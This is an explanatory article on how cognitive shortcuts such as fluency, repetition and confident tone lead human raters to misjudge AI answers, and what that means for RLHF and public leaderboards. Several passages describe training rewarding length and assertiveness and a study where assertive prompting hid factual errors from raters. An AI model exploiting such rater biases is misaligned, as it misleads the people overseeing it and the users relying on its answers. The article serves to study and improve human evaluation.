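# Cognitive heuristics behind human misjudgment of AI answers

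## What raters are asked to do and why they use shortcuts

Raters are people, paid or volunteer, who score AI answers or choose between them. They often cannot verify the answers. They may not know the subject, the answer may contain a dozen separate claims, and they may have no time to look anything up. They then tend to rely on features they can see at once, such as how smoothly the text reads, how sure it sounds, whether it agrees with what they already believed, and how much work seems to have gone into it. Psychologists call such shortcuts cognitive heuristics and have studied them since the early 1970s, first in judgments of probability and later in persuasion. Their findings matter for AI because developers use human ratings both to rank language models (the systems that write the text in chatbots) and to train them, and training can pass a mistake that many raters share on to the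 model.

### The rating tasks

Raters commonly do one of three tasks. In a pairwise comparison, they read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In a scoring task, they give each answer a number, often from 1 to 5. In a verdict task, they mark each answer as correct or incorrect.

The French government runs compar:IA, a public website that uses the pairwise method and is described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). A visitor types any question, and two unnamed language models answer side by side. The visitor reads both answers, continues the conversation if they wish, and votes. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Visitors need no account and receive no pay. Between October 2024 and February 2026 they cast more than 250,000 votes, which the site uses to publish a weekly ranking of models. Termignon and colleagues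 call the rankings indicative rather than definitive because they depend on who visits and what those people ask.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), paid raters recruited through Prolific, an online study platform, did the other two tasks. They judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered yes or no to ten kinds of error, including whether the answer was factually wrong. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, this second group reached 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer but only 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. A refusal is easy to see, whereas a factual error takes work to find. Refusals also lowered the quality scores most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

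Developers also use such judgments to train models, most prominently through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Raters choose between pairs of answers, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score called the reward. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B as e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is the reward. If 70 percent of raters prefer B, a reward model that fits their votes scores B about 0.85 above A. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. In a variant called direct preference optimization, they skip the reward model and train the language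 model on the pairs themselves. Either way, the data include which answer won but not why raters preferred it. compar:IA builds its ranking with the same formula, but scores each model instead of each answer.

### Two answers about humid air

Suppose a rater receives this question: at the same temperature and pressure, is humid air heavier or lighter than dry air?

Answer A is short and hedged: "I think humid air is slightly lighter. Water molecules (18 g/mol) replace nitrogen (28) and oxygen (32), so the average weight should go down."

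Answer B is longer, and nothing in it sounds doubtful: "Humid air is heavier than dry air. It contains everything that dry air contains, and it carries water vapour as well. Because water has weight, every gram of vapour adds to the total. This is why the air feels thick and heavy on a muggy day, and why moisture gathers close to the ground as dew and fog. At the same temperature and pressure, humid air is always the denser of the two."

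Answer A is right. At a given temperature and pressure, a given volume holds very nearly the same number of gas molecules whatever the gas, so each molecule of water vapour takes the place of a heavier molecule instead of adding to the air already there. If 3 molecules in every 100 are water, as on a hot, humid day, the average molecular weight falls from about 29 to about 28.6, which makes the air roughly 1 percent lighter. The mistake in Answer B is the word "adds", and a rater who does not know the fact about volumes is unlikely to notice it. Everything such a rater can see favours B, which reads more easily, sounds more confident, gives more reasons and matches the common impression that damp air is heavy.

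### Answering an easier question

*Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002) defines a heuristic as attribute substitution, a definition Kahneman worked out with the psychologist Shane Frederick. When the attribute a person has to assess, the target attribute, does not come readily to mind, the person instead assesses a related one that does. For the rater of the humid-air answers, the target attribute is correctness, and the substitute might be ease of reading or apparent confidence.

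An experiment about a fictional graduate student, Tom W., shows how completely people can substitute resemblance for likelihood. Psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom as an orderly man with a taste for tidy systems, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. Another group ranked the same fields by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. The two average rankings correlated at 0.97. The fields whose students he most resembled were mostly small, and the experimenters had told the people judging likelihood that the sketch was based on personality tests of doubtful value, so a careful judge would have leaned towards the larger fields.

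People normally do not notice that they have made the exchange. In Kahneman's account, deliberate reasoning monitors quick impressions only loosely. He illustrates this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Of 93 Princeton students, 47 got the price of the ball wrong. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, which is easy to check by adding the two prices. Time pressure and, more surprisingly, a good mood loosen the monitoring further.

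Something similar seems to happen with AI answers. Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different question, partly to check that raters were paying attention. Raters passed this check, scoring the misplaced answer below the other one in the pair over 97 percent of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question, and an accurate product description is still accurate under the wrong heading. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression that affects each separate score. The experiment did not test this directly, and some raters may just have misunderstood the instruction.

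Kahneman considers the objection that people who seem to use a shortcut may have understood the question differently and answered it sensibly. He doubts that this explains cases like Tom W., since educated people know that likelihood and resemblance are different. The objection is stronger for pairwise comparison, where a rater asked which answer is "better" may reasonably count clarity. A vote for the clearer answer is then no mistake, but it is a mistake to treat such votes as evidence that the winning answers are true.

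### When people think it through

Two experiments on persuasion helped establish when people rely on shortcuts. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through the content of a message, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule such as trusting someone they like. She had 207 students read an interview in which a university administrator argued for an unpopular position. He gave either two arguments or six, and came across as either fond of undergraduates or contemptuous of them. The number of arguments, but not his likability, swayed students who expected to discuss his topic at a later session. The pattern reversed among students who expected to discuss a different topic.

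Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, saw a weakness in this design. A reader can tell that a message has six arguments without weighing any of them, so the count may have worked as a shortcut. Answer B, which gives several reasons, would benefit from this shortcut. They therefore used eight arguments every time and varied their quality. Their 145 students heard strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final exam and were told that the proposal came either from a national commission under a Princeton professor or from a high school class. Some were told that the exam might start the next year, others that it was ten years away. Argument quality mattered more to students whom the exam might affect. The source made a significant difference only to students who were told it was ten years away.

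Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) argue that people are unlikely to think systematically unless they are both able and motivated to do so. Paid raters may lack motivation, because they judge answers to questions they did not ask and the consequences fall on others. Visitors to compar:IA ask their own questions and may care a good deal about the answer, but people often ask because they do not know, which leaves them motivated but unable to judge the answer. Applying the two conditions to raters is an extrapolation, since the students in both experiments were deciding whether to agree with a proposal, where no answer was correct. If it holds, urging raters to try harder will do little in cases like humid air, where they lack a fact about gases.

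### Cues and how valid they are

A cue is a feature of an answer that a rater uses as a sign of its quality. The standard framework is the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who built on an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that people judge things they can't observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather, from cues they can observe, such as today's temperature. The model separates how strongly each cue relates to the truth from how strongly it influences the judgment, and measures accuracy by the correlation between judgment and truth. In an early application, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between their estimates and tested IQ was 0.47.

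The separation is useful because poor accuracy can come from the raters or from the answers themselves. Raters may rely on the wrong cues or use good ones inconsistently, in which case training could help. The visible features of an answer may also carry little information about whether it is true, and then raters need outside knowledge, however well they combine those features.

For choices between two things, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, define the validity of a cue as the number of correct inferences it yields divided by the number of inferences it makes possible. Suppose there are 100 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong. If one answer is clearly longer in 80 of the pairs, and the longer one is right in 56 of those, the validity of length is 56/80, or 0.70. At 0.50 a cue is no better than a coin toss, and below that it favors the wrong answer more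 often than not. Validity can vary from one set of pairs to another even when the rater stays the same. Length might have a validity of 0.70 on requests for travel advice and 0.45 on trick questions in physics.

### Whether heuristics are errors

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much to blame heuristics for errors in judgment. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) call heuristics "quite useful" in general but concentrate on the severe and systematic errors they sometimes cause. Their first example is that people judge distance partly by clarity. This works within a single scene, because farther objects look less sharp. But people overestimate distances in poor visibility, when everything is blurred, and underestimate them on clear days.

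Gigerenzer and Brighton object that nearly every experiment in this tradition set out to show people breaking some rule of logic or probability, which made heuristics look like shoddy thinking. They base their own case on a heuristic called take-the-best. To compare two objects, a person checks cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one that distinguishes the objects, and ignores the rest. Across 20 prediction problems, such as which of two cities is larger, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues and predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, the usual statistical method of weighting all the cues, which used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but part of what it fitted was chance variation that did not recur in new cases. Ignoring information can therefore improve a judgment even when getting the information takes no effort.

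Kahneman replies that errors disappear under well-understood conditions, chiefly when the relevant rule comes to mind in time. He also softens the 1974 illustration, noting that people know whether the day is hazy and could allow for it, so the cue leads to error only because they fail to make the correction. On this point the two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) treats a heuristic's performance as an empirical question, which seems right for raters. Where length has a validity of 0.70, a rater who knows no physics will be right 70 percent of the time by always picking the longer answer, and might do worse by trying to judge the content.

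The optimistic case is harder to apply to AI answers. To use take-the-best, people must first acquire a ranking of cues by validity, but raters seldom find out whether the answer they chose was true. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of lens-model studies, identifies information about the task as the most effective form of feedback, which raters largely lack.

People can also keep using a cue after it has stopped being valid. Among human writers, polished and assured prose plausibly goes with knowledge, because both take effort to acquire, but a language model writes polished prose about everything. In the main sample of Hosking and colleagues, errors of grammar and spelling occurred in less than 1 percent of answers, so correct grammar could hardly separate good answers from bad. Training on ratings can make this worse. If raters favour long or confident answers, RLHF rewards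 length and confidence, and the trained model may produce them in right and wrong answers alike. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence of such a shift towards assertiveness. Raters cannot directly see that the cue has become less reliable.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Raters get tired, misread or click at random. Liu and colleagues model this carelessness by assuming that a rater judges some share of the pairs properly and picks either answer with equal probability on the rest. If 80 percent of careful raters would prefer answer A, and raters are careful 70 percent of the time, A receives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71 percent of the votes. Random error of this kind shrinks the margin without changing the winner, so developers need more votes to detect the difference. Liu and colleagues cite reports of noise above 20 percent in many preference datasets, and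 studies in which noisy labels damaged training.

When a systematic error pushes most raters toward the same wrong answer, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each rater independently has a 60 percent chance of picking the right answer, the majority vote of 11 raters is right about 75 percent of the time, and that of 101 raters about 98 percent. If a misleading cue cuts each rater's chance to 40 percent, those figures fall to about 25 percent and 2 percent. On the humid-air question, a large panel of raters who don't know physics would probably choose Answer B, and the panel's size would make the result look dependable.

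The coin-toss model omits this case because it assumes that raters who save effort choose at random. This is a serious limitation here, since research on heuristics suggests that they choose the answer that looks better. Hosking and colleagues found a systematic error when they compared paid raters' marks with their own more careful ones. The paid raters underestimated how often answers contained factual errors, and more so when the answers were assertive. The comparison is weaker because the researchers who supplied the careful marks had also proposed the hypothesis, and they concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

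Overall accuracy can hide errors of this sort, so it helps to measure the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. For example, two groups might each judge 100 answers, half of them wrong. One group accepts 10 of the 50 wrong answers and rejects 20 of the right ones. The other accepts 25 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones. Both groups are 70 percent accurate, but their false positive rates are 20 and 50 percent. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, explains such differences by separating sensitivity (how well a rater tells right answers from wrong) from the criterion (how readily the rater says "correct"). Pairwise comparison yields no false positive rate, because the rater must choose one answer even when both are wrong. The nearest equivalent is how often the wrong answer wins when one answer is right and the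 other wrong. In RLHF, each such win is a reason to give the wrong answer the higher reward.

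## When an answer that is easy to read seems true

Answer B on humid air is easier to read than Answer A, and that alone may make it seem more likely to be true. Psychologists call the felt ease of reading or understanding something processing fluency. Since the late 1970s, they have found, mostly with short trivia statements, that people tend to rate statements as truer when they are easier to process. The average effect is modest, one well-known version of it recently failed to replicate, and very little of the evidence comes from AI answers.

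### What makes a text easy

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) separate perceptual from conceptual fluency in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*. Perceptual fluency is how easily a person makes out the physical form of something. Print, for example, is easier to make out when it contrasts sharply with its background. Conceptual fluency is how easily a person grasps the meaning of something. The last word of a sentence, for example, is easier to grasp when the earlier words prepare the reader for it. Repetition can raise both, because someone who meets a statement again has already seen its words and worked out its meaning.

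Conceptual fluency probably matters more for AI answers, since a rating site normally shows every answer in the same typeface. Answer A puts three molecular weights in one sentence and leaves out the fact about gas volumes needed to make sense of them. Answer B uses everyday words, explains in small steps and mentions muggy days and fog. It also states its central claim twice, first with the word "heavier" and at the end with "denser".

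### Print contrast

In the classic experiment on perceptual fluency, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are somewhat harder. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often than chance. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

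Later work suggests that this conclusion was too broad. Vogel and colleagues compared the effects of contrast and repetition in the same experiment. Their 264 online participants first read 28 trivia statements and rated how interesting each one was. They then saw 56 statements in high or low contrast, half of them new and half paraphrases that changed most of the words of the earlier ones. Half of the participants judged truth on a scale from 1 to 6, and the rest judged how pretty each statement looked. Repetition raised the average truth rating from 4.09 to 4.52, while high contrast raised it only from 4.26 to 4.36. Partial eta squared, the share of variance that an effect explains once the other effects are set aside, was 0.23 for repetition and 0.06 for contrast.

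In a second experiment, 102 participants learned which judgment to make only after each statement had disappeared, so they could not ignore either its content or its appearance. Both effects on judged truth grew, to 0.52 for repetition and 0.14 for contrast, and repetition still had the larger effect. For judgments of beauty, contrast mattered far more than repetition. People seem to rely on whichever kind of ease they consider relevant to the question.

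Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect of contrast on truth judgments in two online studies, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. This matters little for AI rating tasks, where contrast rarely differs between answers. It matters more for the general theory, because contrast was the clearest case of statements being easier to read without differing in content or familiarity.

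### Repetition

There is much more evidence on repetition. In the usual experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later judge a mixture of those statements and new ones. They tend to rate the repeated ones as truer, which psychologists call the truth effect. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) analysed 51 studies and found that, on average, people rated repeated statements 0.53 standard deviations truer than new ones. When people rated the same statements at both encounters, they rated them 0.39 standard deviations truer the second time.

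*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Ye, Attali and colleagues had reason to suspect publication bias, because an earlier review had found that 96 percent of studies reported a significant effect, and the small studies in their own collection showed suspiciously large effects. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 64 percent of the ratings of repeated statements would then be above the average rating of new ones, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect. Results varied widely between studies, and the effect was only 0.17 standard deviations for statements drawn from news headlines.

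Several of their comparisons bear on raters:

- Repetition helped false statements about as much as true ones.
- Restating the gist worked at least as well as repeating the exact words, though only 16 of the 366 estimates tested this.
- Limiting the time for the final judgment to five seconds or less made no reliable difference. Nor did a general warning that some statements might be false.
- The effect fell to 0.10 when people had judged the truth of the statements at the first encounter, against 0.42 when they had done some unrelated task. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that this protection fades after about two days.

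A rater sees repeated claims when two models make the same mistake, or when one answer restates its point, as Answer B does. The last finding suggests that a rater who marks each answer as correct or incorrect on first reading is better protected than one who only picks a favourite, because picking a favourite doesn't require judging whether an answer is true. That finding comes from single sentences, so applying it to whole answers is an extrapolation.

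It is less clear whether effort helps. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the effect persisted among people who knew the relevant fact or were rewarded for accuracy. But Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello varied motivation and mental capacity at the moment of judgment and found a smaller repetition effect when people had both. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) found in *The illusory certainty* that repetition also makes people more confident in their truth judgments, whether or not the statement is true. An organiser who keeps only raters' confident verdicts may therefore keep many of the errors.

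### From "this is easy" to "this is true"

Familiarity is a likely link between how easy an answer is to read and how true it seems. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, describe fluency as the sense that processing takes little effort, and familiarity as one way of interpreting that sense. A reader who finds a sentence easy may conclude that they have seen the idea before, and may trust it for that reason. Researchers disagree about how the feeling of ease acquires its meaning.

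Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn from experience to associate ease with truth because the two usually go together. He tested this by training participants on statements in which the easy-to-read, high-contrast ones were false and the hard-to-read ones were true. Afterwards, they judged repeated statements as less likely to be true than new ones, although the training had not involved repetition. This is strong evidence that what people infer from ease can change. But the training does not always transfer to repetition. In a later study by Silva and others, described by Vogel and colleagues, participants had the same kind of training and then judged statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. They distrusted high contrast, as they had learned to, but still trusted repetition.

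Another explanation is that ease feels mildly pleasant, and people may take that feeling as a sign that a statement is true. Stump, Rummel and Voss tested this by flashing a happy, sad or neutral face for 17 milliseconds before each judgment. A sad face shrank the truth effect when participants judged the statements a week after first reading them, but not after ten minutes. In a second experiment, they falsely told one group that hidden images between the statements could affect their mood. This group showed a smaller truth effect, as expected if the others were taking their slight pleasure as a sign of truth. Earlier work by Unkelbach and others suggests otherwise. Positive statements seemed truer than negative ones, but repetition made both seem truer by the same amount.

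Unkelbach and Rom offer a third explanation, which doesn't depend on a feeling of ease. They argue that people judge a statement true when its parts fit with links already in memory, and that reading a statement strengthens those links. In one of their studies, participants who had read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera were then faster to read the claim that *Falstaff* was, but believed it less. If ease alone determined belief, they would have believed it more. Vogel and colleagues reply that reading speed is a poor measure of conceptual fluency. Either way, the result is worrying for pairwise comparison, because *Falstaff* was Verdi's last opera, and reading the false claim first made people less likely to believe the true one. The same might happen to a rater who reads Answer B and then Answer A, because Answer A connects the same ideas of water, air and weight in a way that conflicts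 with Answer B.

### Noticing where the ease comes from

People rely less on ease when they can see that something irrelevant caused it. According to research cited by Vogel and colleagues, people tend to like things more after seeing them often, but this tendency weakens once they realise they have seen them before. The false story about hidden images seems to have worked the same way, by giving participants another explanation for how they felt.

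People may also ignore how easy a statement is to process when they have a better cue. In an experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants saw whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. They relied entirely on this information, and pictures that presumably made the statements easier to process had no effect. Blind comparisons of AI answers hide the models' names for good reasons, but this leaves raters with fewer cues besides how the text feels to read.

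Readers probably find it hardest to discount ease of reading when the prose is well written. Someone who struggles to read pale yellow letters can blame the colour, but a reader who follows an explanation easily sees no such obvious cause and will naturally credit the idea itself for being clear. Sometimes that is correct, because a confused idea is hard to explain well. The warnings that Ye and colleagues found ineffective told people that some statements might be false, but not why a particular statement feels right. A warning about the feeling itself might work better, though readers would have to apply it to text whose style they cannot easily separate from its substance.

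Making answers harder to read is not a promising remedy. Alter and others reported that people reasoned more accurately about problems in a hard-to-read font, but *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that other researchers have struggled to replicate this. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, add that some of the reported benefits may come from the text's unusual look, which attracts attention, rather than from the difficulty of reading it.

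### Whether ease is a reasonable cue

If people learned from experience to trust statements that are easy to process, the habit may be useful. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach defend it by arguing that people encounter true statements more often than false ones. This could work for repeated claims, for example. The question of which country Osorno is in has one correct answer and many incorrect ones. If you ask ten people separately, those who know will all say Chile, while those who guess will name various countries, so the claim a listener hears most often is probably true.

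The same reasoning can apply to clear prose. Suppose that 70 of every 100 claims a person reads are true. Suppose also that people who know their subject write more clearly, so that 60 percent of the true claims are easy to read but only 30 percent of the false ones are. Then 42 true claims and 9 false ones are easy to read, so 82 percent of the easy claims are true. Of the hard claims, 28 are true and 21 are false, so 57 percent are true. A reader who cannot check the claims therefore has good reason to lean towards the easy ones.

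Now suppose that a language model writes the 100 claims, again with 70 true, and that 95 percent of both the true and the false ones are easy to read. An easy claim is now true 70 percent of the time, the same as the base rate, but a reader who still relies on ease will treat it as 82 percent likely to be true. In a pairwise comparison, both answers will usually be easy to read, so the rater must use something else to choose between them. When the rater judges answers one at a time, the criterion for calling an answer true will probably shift, which raises the false positive rate.

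One finding counts against this prediction. Stump, Rummel and Voss cite an experiment by Dechêne and others in which the truth effect appeared only when participants saw easy and hard statements mixed together. If ease has to stand out to have an effect, a rater who reads only smooth answers may stop responding to it, and acceptance would not rise. But a polished answer might still stand out against the emails, forum posts and student essays that the rater reads during the week. The trivia experiments cannot settle this because they only compared statements within the same session.

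Repetition is also a less valid cue when the sources are not independent. Ten answers from one model do not independently confirm a claim, because a false claim learned in training can appear in all of them. Models trained on much the same text may also share errors. The belief that damp air is heavier than dry air may be one such error, since many people have probably repeated it in writing. On questions like this, the more familiar claim is wrong, so the validity of familiarity as a cue falls below 0.50.

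Unkelbach's training experiment suggests that people can learn to interpret ease of reading differently. But his participants needed feedback to do so, and raters seldom get any.

### What researchers have measured on AI text

The closest controlled experiments vary how an answer is presented. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, gave 1,222 people the same information as a static encyclopedia page, a video of a chatbot typing its answer, or the voice of a smart speaker. The topics included appendicitis and the sinking of the Titanic. The information was accurate for half of the topics and contained deliberate errors for the other half. Readers could catch some of these errors without knowing the subject, such as the advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. Participants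 rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was.

In both experiments, participants were worse at distinguishing accurate from inaccurate information when they heard it than when they read it on the static page. The chatbot and the static page did not differ significantly in the first experiment, but in the second, participants who watched the chatbot were worse at telling the accurate texts from the flawed ones. Together, the experiments provide some evidence that a chat format weakens error detection, but this evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants also said that they generally trusted encyclopedias more than chatbots, but they did not apply this caution to the texts they were given.

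Processing fluency does not explain these differences. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the chatbot's text and the static text almost equally easy to understand, at 5.95 and 5.97 in the first experiment and 5.77 and 5.90 in the second. They found the spoken version hardest to follow but rated it more credible than the static page. They also had a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being when using either conversational form than when reading the static page. Within the experiments, people who found the material easier also found it more credible, as fluency theory predicts. But they rated ease only once, after judging all the texts, and someone who already believes a text may well remember it as easy.

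An older study is more directly about quality ratings. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and others (2023) trained smaller, openly available language models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted automatic tests showed that imitation had closed little or none of the gap in ability, except on the kinds of task that the training examples covered heavily. The researchers concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and that the raters had missed the difference. Models have improved enormously since then, so the study is weak evidence about the accuracy of current ones, but it remains a clear case of raters failing to see a large difference in accuracy between answers written in a similar style. The study can't show how much of this was due to ease of reading,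 because the imitation models also copied ChatGPT's structure and assured tone, and it was not designed to separate these effects.

*From AI labels to trust* (Fu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) varied ease of viewing while keeping content fixed. The 617 participants watched the same AI-generated instructional video, either sharp or blurred and with or without an AI label. The study tested video rather than written answers, and the explanation was accurate in every version, so it could not show whether a clearer picture makes people more likely to miss errors.

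None of these studies varied how easily an AI answer reads while holding its correctness fixed. The claim that fluency leads raters to accept wrong AI answers is therefore an inference from studies of trivia statements. The effect may sometimes run the other way, since raters sometimes pass faulty computer programs because the code is too hard to follow. A direct test could use the humid-air question. An experimenter could rewrite Answer A in words as plain as Answer B's ("water molecules weigh less than the ones they push out, so damp air is lighter"), keep its length and hedge unchanged, and see how many votes change.

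## When an answer that sounds sure seems correct

Answer A on humid air opens with "I think" and ends by saying that the average weight "should" go down. Answer B has no such words. A rater who knows no physics may take this as evidence that the writer of Answer B knows the subject better. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic: people infer that a source is accurate or expert because it sounds sure. This inference often works between people, because those who know a subject tend to be surer about it. Most of the studies below find that people also make this inference about machines, where a sure tone is probably a weaker sign of being right. One study of lie detection seems to contradict them, partly because of how the researchers measured disagreement.

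### Measuring how far advice moves people

Psychologists often study trust in confident sources with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, makes an estimate alone, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, an adviser says 300, and the judge settles on 240. The judge has moved 40 of the 100 metres towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if the judge had ignored the advice and 1 if the judge had adopted it. Judges usually move less than halfway, even when the adviser knows as much as they do. If researchers change only how sure the adviser sounds, any change in the weight comes from the tone.

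The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it shows how far judges moved but not whether they moved closer to the truth. It also requires numerical estimates, so for verdicts such as "correct" or "incorrect", researchers instead count how often people switch. Raters of AI answers rarely make a first estimate before reading the answer, so nobody learns what they would have thought without it.

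### When a confident adviser's errors come to light

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had people compare hypothetical financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities and to think this adviser knew more, even though the adviser was overconfident.

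In *The persuasive power of knowledge*, Pulford and others (2018) tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence persuades others. Pairs of people earned money for correctly identifying a target, but only one member of each pair had good information about it. The better-informed members tended to be more confident, and their confidence persuaded their partners. The effect was similar whether the pairs talked face to face or through a computer, so it seems to depend more on words than on posture or tone of voice. The heuristic was useful in these pairs because confidence came from knowledge and both partners wanted the right answer.

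People also punish misplaced confidence when they can see it. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney and others (2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure about the mistaken detail. After an error, the less confident witness could seem more credible than the confident one. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that when participants learned how accurate advisers were, they gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident but inaccurate. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's track record when the adviser sounded more confident.

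Like the people without feedback, raters of AI answers mostly get none. In a blind comparison, even a rater who catches a confident mistake cannot use it to judge the same model's later answers. If the last finding applies to raters, they will also be least likely to look up the claims that sound most certain.

### How much a sure tone is worth

How much a sure tone should change a rater's belief that an answer is right depends on how much more often right answers sound sure than wrong ones do. The likelihood ratio is the share of right answers that sound sure divided by the share of wrong answers that do. To update the belief, the rater converts the prior probability that the answer is right into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability. The numbers in the example below are invented.

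Suppose that 60 percent of answers to some kind of question are right, so the prior odds are 1.5. If human advisers sound sure in 80 percent of their right answers and 40 percent of their wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds rise to 3, and a sure-sounding answer has a 0.75 probability of being right. If a language model sounds sure in 95 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones, the ratio is about 1.06. The odds rise only to about 1.58, and the probability to 0.61. As with ease of reading, a rater who goes by experience with people will trust the model too much, giving its sure-sounding answers a 0.75 probability of being right instead of 0.61.

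The same numbers affect how often a sure tone can help in a pairwise comparison. If each pair has one right and one wrong answer, and their tones are independent, exactly one of the human advisers' answers sounds sure in 56 of 100 pairs. That answer is right in 48 of those 56, a cue validity of 0.86. With the model, exactly one answer sounds sure in only 14 of 100 pairs, and the validity is 0.68. A rater who goes by tone will still do better than chance on those 14 pairs but gets no help from tone on the other 86.

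Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which people and four language models predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and forecasting football games. Both groups were overconfident beforehand, but after the tasks only the people seemed able to adjust their estimates. The study measured the models' estimates of their own scores, not how sure their answers sounded, but the results fit the idea that a model's stated confidence responds less to its mistakes than a person's does.

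### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested how raters respond to sure-sounding AI text by adding instructions, hidden from the raters, that changed the tone of answers to the same kinds of request. One instruction told the model to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Another told it to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable. Two more varied complexity, asking for either short words, as if for a child, or long words and technical terms, as if from an expert. Including answers written without an added instruction, there were 1,500 answers from five models.

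As before, separate groups of paid raters scored quality and marked errors, and a third group rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers for each type of error. The table shows how often the raters and the researchers found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Marked by paid raters | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
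| None added | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in the assertive answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but the paid raters marked errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often. Even if all the raters' marks were right, they caught about one in eleven of the errors in assertive answers and somewhat more than half of those in cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims, which may be why they had fewer errors.

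These percentages are rough. If the 300 checked answers were spread evenly over the five versions, each figure in the right-hand column is based on about 60 answers and perhaps a dozen errors. The researchers left out refusals, but report that including them did not significantly change their conclusions.

The raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay in every experiment was above £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. With so little time, many raters probably looked up only the claims that seemed doubtful, and an assertive answer contains fewer of those.

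Complex language did not have the same effect on judgments of fact. Raters marked factual errors in 4.4 percent of the complex answers and 5.1 percent of the simple ones. The researchers found errors in 18.6 and 25 percent, so if anything the complex answers deserved more trust. But tone and vocabulary did affect how raters judged repetition, which seems easy to spot. The researchers found repetition in 10.5 percent of the assertive answers and 15.2 percent of the complex ones, while raters marked it in only 1.2 and 3.2 percent. Like the misplaced answers described earlier, this suggests that raters do not judge each criterion separately.

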